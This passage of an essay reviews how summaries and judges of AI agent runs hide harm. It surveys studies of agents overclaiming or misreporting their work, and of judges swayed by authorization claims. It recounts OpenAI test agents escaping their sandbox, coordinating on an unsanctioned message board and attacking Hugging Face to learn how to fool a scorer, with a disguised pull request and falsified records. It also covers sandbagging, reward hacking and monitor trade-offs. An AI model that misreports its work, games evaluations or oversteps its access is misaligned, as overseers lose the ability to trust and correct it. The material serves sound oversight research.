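Moreover, the claim of authorization came from the instructions, not from the agent. The test is therefore evidence about the effect of other text in the record a judge reads, and only indirectly about agents' descriptions of themselves. This is still a practical danger, because someone who uses an agent to steal data can write anything in the instructions.

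Authorization, unlike a euphemism, can change whether an act is wrong. Copying someone's files is harmless if the owner has agreed to it, but calling a disconnection a "service adjustment" doesn't make it less harmful to the person who needs the oxygen. A judge is right to consider permission, and errs only if it accepts a claim of permission that it can't check. All 30 runs in the test were harmful, so we can't tell whether the judge became worse at distinguishing harmful runs from harmless ones or just less willing to flag any run.

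In the command-line and browser settings, the trajectory judge missed 31 harms, and in 27 of these its written reasons cited authorization, instructions or routine. But "authorized" and similar terms appeared about as often in the misses (55%) as in the correct catches (54%), so they don't explain the misses. Instructions and routine look more important.

| Reason the judge gave | 31 misses | 35 correct catches |
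|---|---|---|
| The environment or action was authorized | 17 | 19 |
| The agent did as instructed | 16 | 1 |
| The operation was routine | 11 | 0 |

Calling a harmful act "routine" is close to relabeling it, since that puts the act in a harmless category. The supervisor who knew the power was off but thought of it as routine debt collection made the same mistake.

These counts come from a keyword search, and nobody had checked by hand whether the judge relied on the reasons it mentioned. The researchers also chose the keywords after reading the misses, which made matches more likely. When they ran a different keyword list on all their settings, including the recorded runs, it matched only 22 of 61 misses.

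The agents' narration in this test was selective but true. The researchers also tried to test whether a judge would believe a report of something that never happened, but the agent refused to write one. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested such false reports on ordinary web tasks. Across 800 runs, it found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, made model judges accept more failed work. Invented progress generally had a larger effect than a confident style.

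### How often agents misdescribe their work

Agents also make false claims when no one has rewritten their reasoning. Studies from 2026 report rates from under 2% to 80%, largely because they count different things.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started with 500 randomly chosen sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and compared 435 of the agents' reports with the records of the work. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record supported. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, but the agent had no good grounds for making them.

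In a separate collection of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted to after a user objected, 69% overstated success. One agent added code to set up a database and told the user that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors because the new code was discarding every instruction it was supposed to run. A list of the agent's actions would have looked fine, since it had changed the code. It was wrong only about what the change achieved.

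Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, looked at the narrower question of whether agents admit to leaving work undone. They ran 12 models on five file-review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

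In 409 of those 774 runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. The researchers call this overclaiming, meaning that a report describes work that the agent's own transcript shows it didn't do. In another 213 runs, the report didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Reports were therefore misleading in 80.4% of the runs with incomplete reviews, or 55% of all runs.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that overclaimed failed to report 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 77%. Their reports are still safer, because a reader who knows the review was incomplete has a reason to check the rest. A reviewer who ranked the reports by how thorough they sounded would have trusted many that overclaimed.

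The tasks were deliberately long and demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so 80% is not an estimate for agents' work in general. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to sub-agents increased the number of files read, but in all six models tested, at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani measured "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't. For example, a customer-service agent might say it has issued a refund when the database contains no refund. Of 1,730 failed customer-service runs, 616 (36%) ended this way. Those 616 were 6% of all 9,876 runs in the collection, most of which succeeded. On a set of personal-app tasks, the rate among failed runs by older models was 76%, excluding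 runs in which the agent reported no result and agent designs that always reported success.

In the customer-service collection, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, compared with 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the device. The tasks also differed in other ways, but it may be harder to make a false claim to someone who can check it.

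Advani also had five judge models read a sample of the customer-service runs. The best judge would rate a false success as more suspicious than a real one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the bell-curve model, that is a d′ of only about 0.5. The judges rated runs that contained confident claims of completion as more successful, whether or not the runs had succeeded.

Newer models may do better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the trajectories behind them, and asked it whether the reports contained any unfaithful claims. It scored about 80% on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, and a more detailed procedure raised this to 93%. The tasks also differed, because Yang's judge checked a report against the evidence, while Advani's judges decided whether a task had succeeded.

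Other studies measure the share of complaints that involve misreporting rather than how often agents misreport. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Inaccurate reports of the agent's own work made up 22.58% of these episodes. The data exclude false reports that developers believed. The share rose over time, but the overall rate of problems fell, so agents may not have been misreporting more often.

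For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 accounts of agents' failures from Reddit posts. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had reported actions it never took. Again, these are only the cases that somebody discovered and posted about.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rate. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, with a description for the people who decide whether to accept it. In 406 of 23,247 requests written by agents (1.7%), the description clearly didn't match the code. The researchers used a formula that checked, for example, whether a request that mentioned tests had changed any test files. The formula found only about 55% of the mismatches that human checkers identified, and it couldn't detect a false claim that a fix worked.

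| Study | What counted as misreporting | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37% | 435 reports from real coding sessions |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a complete review, or silence about the gap | 80% | 774 incomplete file reviews |
| Advani | Claim of a completed action that didn't happen | 36% | 1,730 failed customer-service runs |
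| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate report that a developer challenged | 23% | 16,118 problems in coding sessions |
| Mittal and colleagues | Report of actions the agent never took | 10% | 6,623 failures described on Reddit |
| Gong and colleagues | Description that clearly didn't match the code | 1.7% | 23,247 pull requests |

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether agents did their work properly, so the rates don't measure how often agents' reports hide harm to people. An agent that accurately reported a disconnection but didn't mention the oxygen equipment would pass most of these checks, because everything it said was true. The rates do show that reviewers shouldn't judge a summary against the agent's own report. The commands and tool results are a better standard, although agents in the attack on Hugging Face, described in the next section, falsified some of those too.

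### Whether people would make the same mistakes

Setia and colleagues compared language models as judges and did not test people. A human reviewer could make the trajectory judge's mistakes only if she read what it read, and most reviewers read much less. Someone who reads only the agent's report can't check its claim that all went as instructed against the commands the agent ran, so she might miss more than the judge did.

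She would also have to take "as instructed" or "routine" to mean that nobody was harmed. Experiments have found that people judge acts more leniently when the wording is softer, but those experiments didn't vary whether somebody had approved the act. A person may also know things that a judge model doesn't. The supervisor who told the agent to clear the overdue accounts knows that she never agreed to cut off anyone's oxygen, so the words "as instructed" might alarm her. A safety reviewer at another company doesn't know what the supervisor agreed to, and so is in much the same position as the model.

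Finally, the reviewer would have to rely on the account even when she could check it. The pull requests suggest she might not, because maintainers accepted only 28.3% of those with clearly mismatched descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the rest. But maintainers may have rejected many of the mismatched ones for other reasons. More than half came from GitHub Copilot, and some descriptions were only placeholders for unfinished work, which a maintainer would reject without comparing the description with the code. Maintainers accepted 3.4% of Copilot's mismatched pull requests and 59.4% of its others. The gap was much smaller for OpenAI's Codex, at 62.5% and 87.2%.

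Other evidence suggests that people check less as they come to trust an agent. Before their experiment with programmers, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they had checked the system's work at first but stopped once they knew it was doing a good job. Another became careful again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, but someone reading a false report of success gets no such warning.

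Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate short descriptions of agents' failures. The users expected the kinds of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice. Reports of actions the agent never took were among the failures they rated both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions about invented scenarios, so they don't measure how many false reports the same people would catch. One participant had stopped trusting the agent's summaries of code changes and now always looked at the changes directly.

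Testing people directly would require little new material, since Setia and colleagues have released their code and results. Researchers could show reviewers the same harmful actions with and without a claim of authorization. They would also need harmless runs with the same claims, including some where the permission was real, to find out whether reviewers can still tell harmful runs from harmless ones.

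## Two reports on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published separate reports, which describe some of the same events in very different styles.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But they all installed software through the same service, Artifactory, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra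 work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the required hacking, but they expected an automated scorer to detect this. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could get past it. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually make the check they expected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

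### What OpenAI staff had already seen

Staff had noticed the message board well before the attack. OpenAI states in its technical report that around May 26 an internal team "observed an agent engage in message board activity" and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as "an improvised message board and a network pivot", meaning a stepping stone to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

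On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, and the next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. When evaluations restarted on July 7, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant.

Responders knew about the board on June 27, but their leaders still didn't eight days later. The Columbia briefings were similar, but investigators there had a record of what the engineers and the managers each heard. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues say whether staff read raw records, automated alerts or summaries, or quote anything staff wrote at the time. "Improvised message board" could be a responder's phrase from June or a report writer's phrase from August, so we can't tell whether a bland description made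 the activity seem less serious.

OpenAI has only partly explained why nobody escalated these warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion post to the technical report, admits to weaknesses in how the company handled early signs of misbehaviour. The technical report adds that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit existing categories of safety or security incident. Neither document explains the advice on June 27. Perhaps responders saw hacking as normal in a hacking test and considered the scan explained once they had traced it to ExploitGym. That would resemble the mistake made by Setia and colleagues' judge model, which treated harmful actions as routine.

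Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI teams saw the message board several times and decided not to interfere or tell their superiors. The June 27 advice supports part of this. But OpenAI reports only that a team saw the activity in late May, so that team may not have made any decision about it.

OpenAI's shorter accounts leave out some of these warnings. The table of key events at the end of the technical report omits the late May sighting and the June 27 alert. It also describes what responders found on July 5 as "unusual Artifactory activity", while the main text calls it "an administrator-level compromise". The companion post mentions the late May sighting but not the June 27 alert. But the shorter accounts aren't always milder. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier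 response", and in the companion post that they "should have".

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shortened the story further, saying that agents used the message board itself to move through the network. The technical report describes two separate uses of Artifactory, one as a message board and the other as a stepping stone through the network.

### The same events, described twice

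The table compares short phrases from the two reports about three events.

| Event | OpenAI's technical report | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| July 8: agents discover the message board | "additional agents found the message board" | Quote an agent: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" |
| July 10: an agent finds logins for Hugging Face | "found 14 Hugging Face user credentials" | Quote the agent: "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH! All prefixed valid, multiple accounts, write tokens!" |
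| An agent proposes a change to Hugging Face's private code | "open a draft pull request" | "malicious draft pull request" with "dishonest metadata" |

In the first two rows, the quotations add excitement but little information about the harm. OpenAI's sentence about the logins is more precise, since it says there were 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two working ones.

The pull request is different because the more vivid version includes an important fact, which is that the agent had titled its request "Draft: CI diagnostics", as if it were a routine technical test. OpenAI doesn't mention this title, so a reader of the technical report wouldn't learn that the agent had disguised what it was doing. But OpenAI does mention that the change never became part of Hugging Face's code, which Wijk and colleagues leave out. Each report omits a fact that readers need to judge how serious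 the episode was.

The technical report is mostly specific and plainly worded. It calls the incident an attack and a compromise, gives the times of many events to the minute, and states that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It gives much less detail about the agents' reasons and doesn't give the number of agents involved.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is the most serious omission from the technical report, which accurately describes the attack as an unintended result of agents trying to solve their tasks. A reader could take that description to mean that the agents hadn't noticed they were acting outside their task.

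On the same day as the technical report, OpenAI published a companion post that quotes the agents' reasoning more than a dozen times. One of the quoted agents recognised that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked login. OpenAI therefore wasn't hiding this material, and the technical report's dry style may reflect its focus on security engineering.

Quotations can also reassure readers. Both the companion post and the outside report describe an agent that asked the others for permission to email a dataset's owner. Another agent refused on ethical grounds. OpenAI cites this refusal and quotations from agents that declined to join the attack as evidence that "some ethical boundaries could remain active". Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. Of 533 agents that were using the board before the attack, more than 90% took part. A reader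 who saw only the quoted refusals would not know how unusual they were.

### How readers reacted

Several writers noticed the difference in style. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the technical report contained no code and none of the "chilling examples of messages" that OpenAI staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference three weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) had also called the details in that talk "chilling". Mowshowitz's first comment on the outside report was "Holy shit", but he found OpenAI's report "corporate" and complained that it had "essentially no verbatim model reasoning".

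Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the outside team's findings "mind-bending and scary". Their examples were mostly facts, such as the number of agents and OpenAI's missed chances to stop them, rather than quotations.

These reactions suggest that wording affects how alarmed readers feel, but the reports differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect. The outside report contained new facts, including the 1,200 and 700 figures and the agents' plan to fool the scorer. It was also longer, at 91 pages to OpenAI's 37, and had a different purpose. The outside team studied how agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, mostly between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI covered a longer period and had to explain its security failures and how it would fix them. Readers also knew who had written each report, and may have trusted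 independent researchers more than a company describing its own mistakes.

None of these writers concluded from OpenAI's report that the attack was minor. They criticised what it left out, and they already knew that agents had broken into another company's systems. Their reactions are therefore evidence about how strongly people respond to a known harm, but they don't show whether a reader of the drier account would miss one. These writers also follow AI closely and had both reports to compare, while a supervisor usually gets one summary.

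The outside report might have been even more vivid without OpenAI's restrictions. A private version contained more than 100 quotations from agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, citing its intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed some emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their conclusions and say the report discloses anything important to them that OpenAI removed.

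### How three people reviewed 1,300 trajectories

Like any reviewer of agents, Wijk and colleagues had too much to read, but on a much larger scale. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 trajectories and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many trajectories were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person would need about 65,000 hours to read them all.

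The researchers had agents do most of the reading. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. In each of 12 searches, the model went through every trajectory looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. It listed relevant passages, explained what was happening and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, went back to some of the trajectories, and wrote up what they found. The researchers read many messages themselves, but mostly saw the parts of trajectories that the agents had picked out.

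In one check of whether they had the right trajectories, the researchers chose 100 messages at random and had an agent search for the writer of each one. The agent found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and probably identified the writers of six more. The researchers concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages.

The researchers had done much worse in an earlier check, finding the writers of only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. For that check, OpenAI had supplied about 285 trajectories, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A more thorough search by OpenAI found the writers of 6 messages. OpenAI then provided the larger collection. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" as a result.

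Tracing messages to their writers shows whether the evidence was there, but not whether the model described it correctly. The researchers checked the model's work by reading passages themselves, which was difficult because the messages made little sense out of context and the analysis ran to more than a thousand pages. They also validated some of the data separately. For example, they asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 agent actions and found that most of their own estimates were close.

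The researchers caught several mistakes, some of them late. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of trajectories. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed that agents in the attack had falsified parts of some records. The researchers expect they missed other errors.

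Some important findings rest on work that nobody checked closely. For example, the model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, and found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. The researchers didn't have time to inspect these classifications in detail. This makes the figure of 97 less certain, although the agents' messages and quoted reasoning support the same conclusion.

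Wijk and colleagues were particularly concerned that the model's summaries were too kind to the agents. They found that the model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose trajectory it was reading. Their clearest example is the draft pull request, which an agent had submitted using stolen logins and a harmless-sounding label. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and the researchers called the write-up substantially misleading.

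They then had a second analysis agent review the episode. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the request. The three researchers rejected this reading, but they don't explain why they looked at the episode again, so we can't estimate how many similar write-ups they accepted.

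## Summary formats that keep harm visible

Researchers studying the Hugging Face attack could reject their model's charitable account of the draft pull request because they still had the trajectory behind it. A supervisor with forty summaries to review in a morning is unlikely to have time to read every trajectory, so the summaries themselves need to make harm easier to spot. Designers have tried at least six ways to do this, but few have measured whether reviewers then catch more harm.

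### What each format keeps

The simplest way to keep harm visible is to copy the important lines word for word. Quoting "FLAG: home oxygen equipment at this address" avoids any loss from paraphrase, but someone has to choose that line. Sun and colleagues group excerpts by task and keep each one's place in the log, so a reader can see what came before it. They label tasks only as current or past, which doesn't hint at where a problem might be. Automated monitors sometimes do better on selected excerpts than on full transcripts. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports a test in which having one model choose excerpts for another to score raised detection by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. People may not benefit in the same way. Players of the scalex.dev game read exact commands and still missed a third of the threats.

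A summary can link each statement to the log, as Anthropic's misuse reports also do, so that readers can check it. Links don't help with omitted facts, because there is no statement to link from. A list of assumptions and unmet requirements can reveal choices that a list of actions leaves out. This format did best in Microsoft's small comparison, though the mistakes there were plain errors.

A summary can also include who was affected and how. In the closest test, Hossain and colleagues' approval screen showed a consequence and may have worked slightly better than a log with the same facts.

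Comparing a system's state before and after a run can reveal harm without relying on the agent's account. *LITMUS* (2026), which tests whether agents will carry out dangerous instructions on a Linux computer, records both states with read-only commands. One model judges what the agent wrote, another judges what happened on the computer, and people re-label a sample. The earlier record reveals deletions, which are hard to detect from the final state alone. But the comparison would miss harm that began and ended between the two records, such as an hour-long power cut.

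A random sample of raw records is the only one of the six that doesn't depend on anyone recognising in advance what matters. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) adds an economic argument for sampling. In its model, rare audits can deter an agent from misconduct if it can't destroy the evidence or learn which runs the auditors will pick, but stronger auditing also makes the remaining violations better hidden. This is a theory about agents that respond to penalties in their training, and it doesn't address how well a person reads the sampled records.

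| Format | What it keeps | What it can miss | Tested on people | Tested on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim excerpts | Exact commands and results | Lines nobody selected | No test found of excerpts from a run | Yes |
| Links to the log | A way to check each statement | Facts with no statement | Yes, for plain errors | No test found |
| Assumptions and unmet requirements | Choices the agent made silently | Assumptions nobody recognised | Yes, for plain errors | No test found |
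| Who was affected and how | The consequence | Effects outside the record | Partly, for breaches of instructions | No test found |
| Before-and-after checks | Changes in the world | Failed attempts and temporary harms | No test found | Yes |
| Random raw records | Everything in the sampled runs | Rare harms outside the sample | No test found | Only as a baseline in simulations |

Tests of model reviewers also show why summaries should link to the full record. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a model reviewer cleared 33 of 505 runs in which research agents had cheated on an evaluation. Reading more of the agents' actions helped expose the cheating but didn't always settle whether their methods supported the scientific claims.

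### Removing detail to find where to look

Abstraction can help people find misbehaviour, even though it made the summary "14 account status changes processed" almost useless. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for discovering problems that nobody has thought to look for.

Hodoscope first has a model condense every action into two lines of about ten words each, one for what the agent did and one for why. The model drops names, file paths and other details of the particular project, so that the same action in two projects gets nearly the same summary. The tool then places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together. To find what is distinctive about one group of runs, such as those of a particular AI model, it calculates at each point on the map

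difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

and colours the areas where the difference is large. A reviewer clicks on points in these areas to read the raw actions.

Zhong and colleagues used this to find a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the testers have removed. The original code was still in each project's history, and a cluster of history searches by the model MiniMax-M2.5 stood out on the map. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. When the researchers gave a judge model a similar search from another test, it labelled the search "a routine investigation step". The judge flagged the problem only when its input included a report describing it.

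The researchers also estimated how many actions, on average, a reviewer would have to read before reaching a clear case of misbehaviour. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and SWE-bench contains real software faults to fix.

| How the reviewer picks actions | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
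| At random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Without the summaries, the tool did no better than random selection on SWE-bench. Actions from the same project may then group together because they share vocabulary. These figures come from a program that recognised known kinds of cheating, so they measure how well the tool ordered the list rather than whether human reviewers notice harm. The researchers were the only people who reviewed actions, and they needed less than ten minutes for each discovery.

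Hodoscope's summaries would be a poor basis for judging the power cut. The model that writes them is instructed not to summarise the content of successful output, so it would probably omit the oxygen flag, which was in the output when the agent read account 0417. All 14 disconnections would probably become something like "Sent a disconnect command to a customer's meter. For clearing an overdue account." If other models had set up payment plans for the same customers, the disconnections would form a distinctive cluster and a reviewer would have reason to open one. If every model had disconnected the customers, the disconnections would not stand out. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that a very rare act may not form a visible cluster. The abstract summaries are used to select actions for review, and a person then judges the raw action.

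One of its rules is that a summary must make clear when an action failed, with words such as "Attempted to". This rule would improve almost any summary.

The researchers also added six concrete examples of cheating to the instructions for judge models. This helped two weaker models, but a stronger one's hit rate fell from 86% to 58% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, possibly because it focused on the kinds of cheating in the examples. Training human reviewers on a few vivid cases could narrow their attention in the same way, though the researchers didn't test that.

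### Showing the options an agent rejected

A reviewer who learns that an agent disconnected 14 homes may also want to know whether it considered a less drastic option. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays such information for agents that do scientific research. The tool draws a run as a tree with the user's goal at the root. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with its reason for ruling any out, and each result links back to the decision that produced it.

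Before building it, the team interviewed 12 people who use agents for research. All of them had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 when it should have been 2,000.

To test Atlas, 14 researchers each supplied two research questions, and an agent worked on each question for an average of 84 minutes. Participants reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. Both interfaces gave them the complete transcript, including the rejected options. Participants' median rating of how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it.

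Since the transcript already contained the rejected options, the improvement came from arranging the information so that people could find it. But Suh and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings measure how well people felt they understood, not whether they checked the work more accurately. Microsoft's third study is a reason for caution, because participants became more confident in the errors they missed but didn't catch more errors.

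The best hint that Atlas could correct a false impression comes from one of six participants who kept using it for about a week. This person had believed from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

For the power cut, such a tree might show "offer payment plans" as a branch the agent had ruled out. If the agent had never thought of payment plans, that branch would be missing, and a reviewer could easily mistake a tidy tree for a complete list of the alternatives.

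### Too many alarms

In the scalex.dev game, 35.2% of players caught all the threats they saw, but about 40% of those players also blocked more than 20% of the safe commands.

The same trade-off applies to models that read agents' logs. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had five models look for misbehaviour in logs that human reviewers had labelled for METR. When they wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides its abilities. Most sandbagging cases were artificial, because someone had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the auditing.

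At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 runs involved sandbagging, the auditor would catch 80 of them and raise 495 false alarms, about six for each catch. On the bell-curve model, the same auditor would have to flag a third of the harmless runs to catch 98 of the 100, raising almost 3,300 false alarms, or 34 for each catch.

The ratio of false alarms to real catches depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor that caught 98% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would match that ratio only if about 3% of runs were bad. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are very useful for estimating how often agents misbehave but don't look feasible where it is vital to catch nearly every case.

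Developers can also make a model alarmist by accident. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. To keep false alarms low, they had to include models with nothing planted in them. A company that tuned its summariser only on harmful runs might also make it alarmist, and reviewers would then learn to ignore its summaries.

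Readers may also accept a loaded word like "malicious" as a finding when it is only the summariser's opinion. For this reason, *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* had its human checkers ignore such words and first verify what the agent had done. They decided separately whether the action was harmful, whether the user's request was innocent, and whether the agent had planned the action or made a mistake.

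Human checkers agreed with the model on 79.5% of the 166 runs it had flagged as harmful, and on 49 of the 50 runs they checked from those it had passed. The model over-flagged mainly mild harms, and its flags were more reliable when it rated the harm as high or critical. Checkers were unanimous more often about what had happened than about whether an action was harmful. A team can therefore use a summary that describes only the events to agree on what happened before discussing how bad it was.

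### The power cut, rewritten

A plain, specific summary of the power cut, without alarmist wording, could look like this:

> The agent cut off the electricity to 14 homes with bills more than 60 days overdue. One of them, 12 Alder Court (account 0417), is flagged for home oxygen equipment. The agent opened the record with that flag at 09:14:31 and disconnected the home nine seconds later. Its instruction was to clear the overdue accounts, and it assumed that this allowed disconnection. The log contains no warning to customers or approval from a person. At 09:30, the utility's own meter data showed all 14 homes still without power. Nobody has confirmed whether the person who uses the equipment has a backup.

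| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Cut off the electricity" | "Service adjustment" could also mean reconnecting someone |
| "Homes", not "accounts" | A reader can see that people lost something |
| Oxygen equipment in the second sentence | It separates this run from ordinary debt collection, and readers easily miss a fact at the bottom of a list |
| Account number and exact time | A reviewer can find the line in the log |
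| "Nine seconds later" | The log supports this, but not a claim that the agent "ignored" the flag |
| "It assumed that this allowed disconnection" | A list of actions would hide this choice |
| No warning and no approval | Readers seldom notice a missing step unless someone points it out |
| Meter data at 09:30 | The agent didn't write it, and it shows that the danger isn't over |
| "Nobody has confirmed" | It admits what is unknown instead of assuming the best or the worst |

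The summary omits the words "dangerous", "reckless" and "life-threatening" because a reviewer who knows about the oxygen equipment can draw those conclusions herself, and the log doesn't show whether anybody has been hurt. The summary also omits the $212.40 that the household owed and the agent's final check that no overdue accounts remained. Both details are accurate, but neither affects how urgently somebody needs to restore the power.

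The same format should sound calm when nothing is wrong. If the agent had arranged payment plans, the summary could begin, "The agent set up payment plans for 14 homes with overdue bills. One has a flag for home oxygen equipment. No home lost power." Both versions mention the oxygen equipment, so the mention alone doesn't signal a problem.

If the summariser used a softer verb, the surrounding details should weaken its effect, as they did in the experiments on euphemism. It is harder to get the summariser to treat oxygen equipment as important when the power is off. A template could help by requiring every summary to state who has lost something since the run began and what the records show about them. This template is a suggestion, and no one has tested whether models can fill it in reliably.

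### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could find out which features of a summary make reviewers miss harm by writing several summaries of the same runs and changing one feature at a time.

| Version | Summary of the power cut |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Cut off the electricity to 14 homes with overdue bills, one flagged for home oxygen equipment |
| Longer | The same sentence, among six accurate lines about accounts read, balances confirmed and final checks |
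| More abstract | Ended a utility service for 14 customers with overdue bills, one with a medical flag |
| Softer | Discontinued the electricity supply to 14 homes with outstanding balances, one flagged for home oxygen equipment |

The longer version adds only routine facts, so it tests length without changing the information about the harm. The softer version avoids "service adjustment" because that phrase hides what happened as well as softening it. Before the experiment, a separate group should write down what they think each softer phrase means, and the researchers should keep only the phrases that this group understands correctly. Combining the three changes in every possible way gives eight versions. Another group should read the full trajectories, which would have to be short enough to finish.

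Each harmful run needs a harmless counterpart that looks similar. For example, an agent might cut off the electricity to 14 empty homes, one with an old flag for oxygen equipment, at the owners' request. Without such runs, reviewers could score well by flagging every summary that mentioned oxygen. Some of the harmless runs should be honest failures, in which the agent didn't finish its task but hurt nobody. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compares monitors that see only an agent's final report with monitors that also see its complete action log. It counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on successes.

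Reviewers should be people who do this kind of work, and each should see only one version of any run. For every run, they would decide whether to flag it and rate how serious it was. They should also say what they think happened, but only at the end and for a few runs, because the question could make them read more carefully. The harmful runs should come in random positions because reviewers may become less engaged over time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on.

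Suppose reviewers flag 80% of harmful runs with one kind of summary, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 70% with another. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, which corresponds to 1.96 on the bell curve. They also want an 80% chance, or *power*, of detecting a real fall of this size, which corresponds to 0.84. The number of judgements of harmful runs needed in each group is

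n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)²

n = 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

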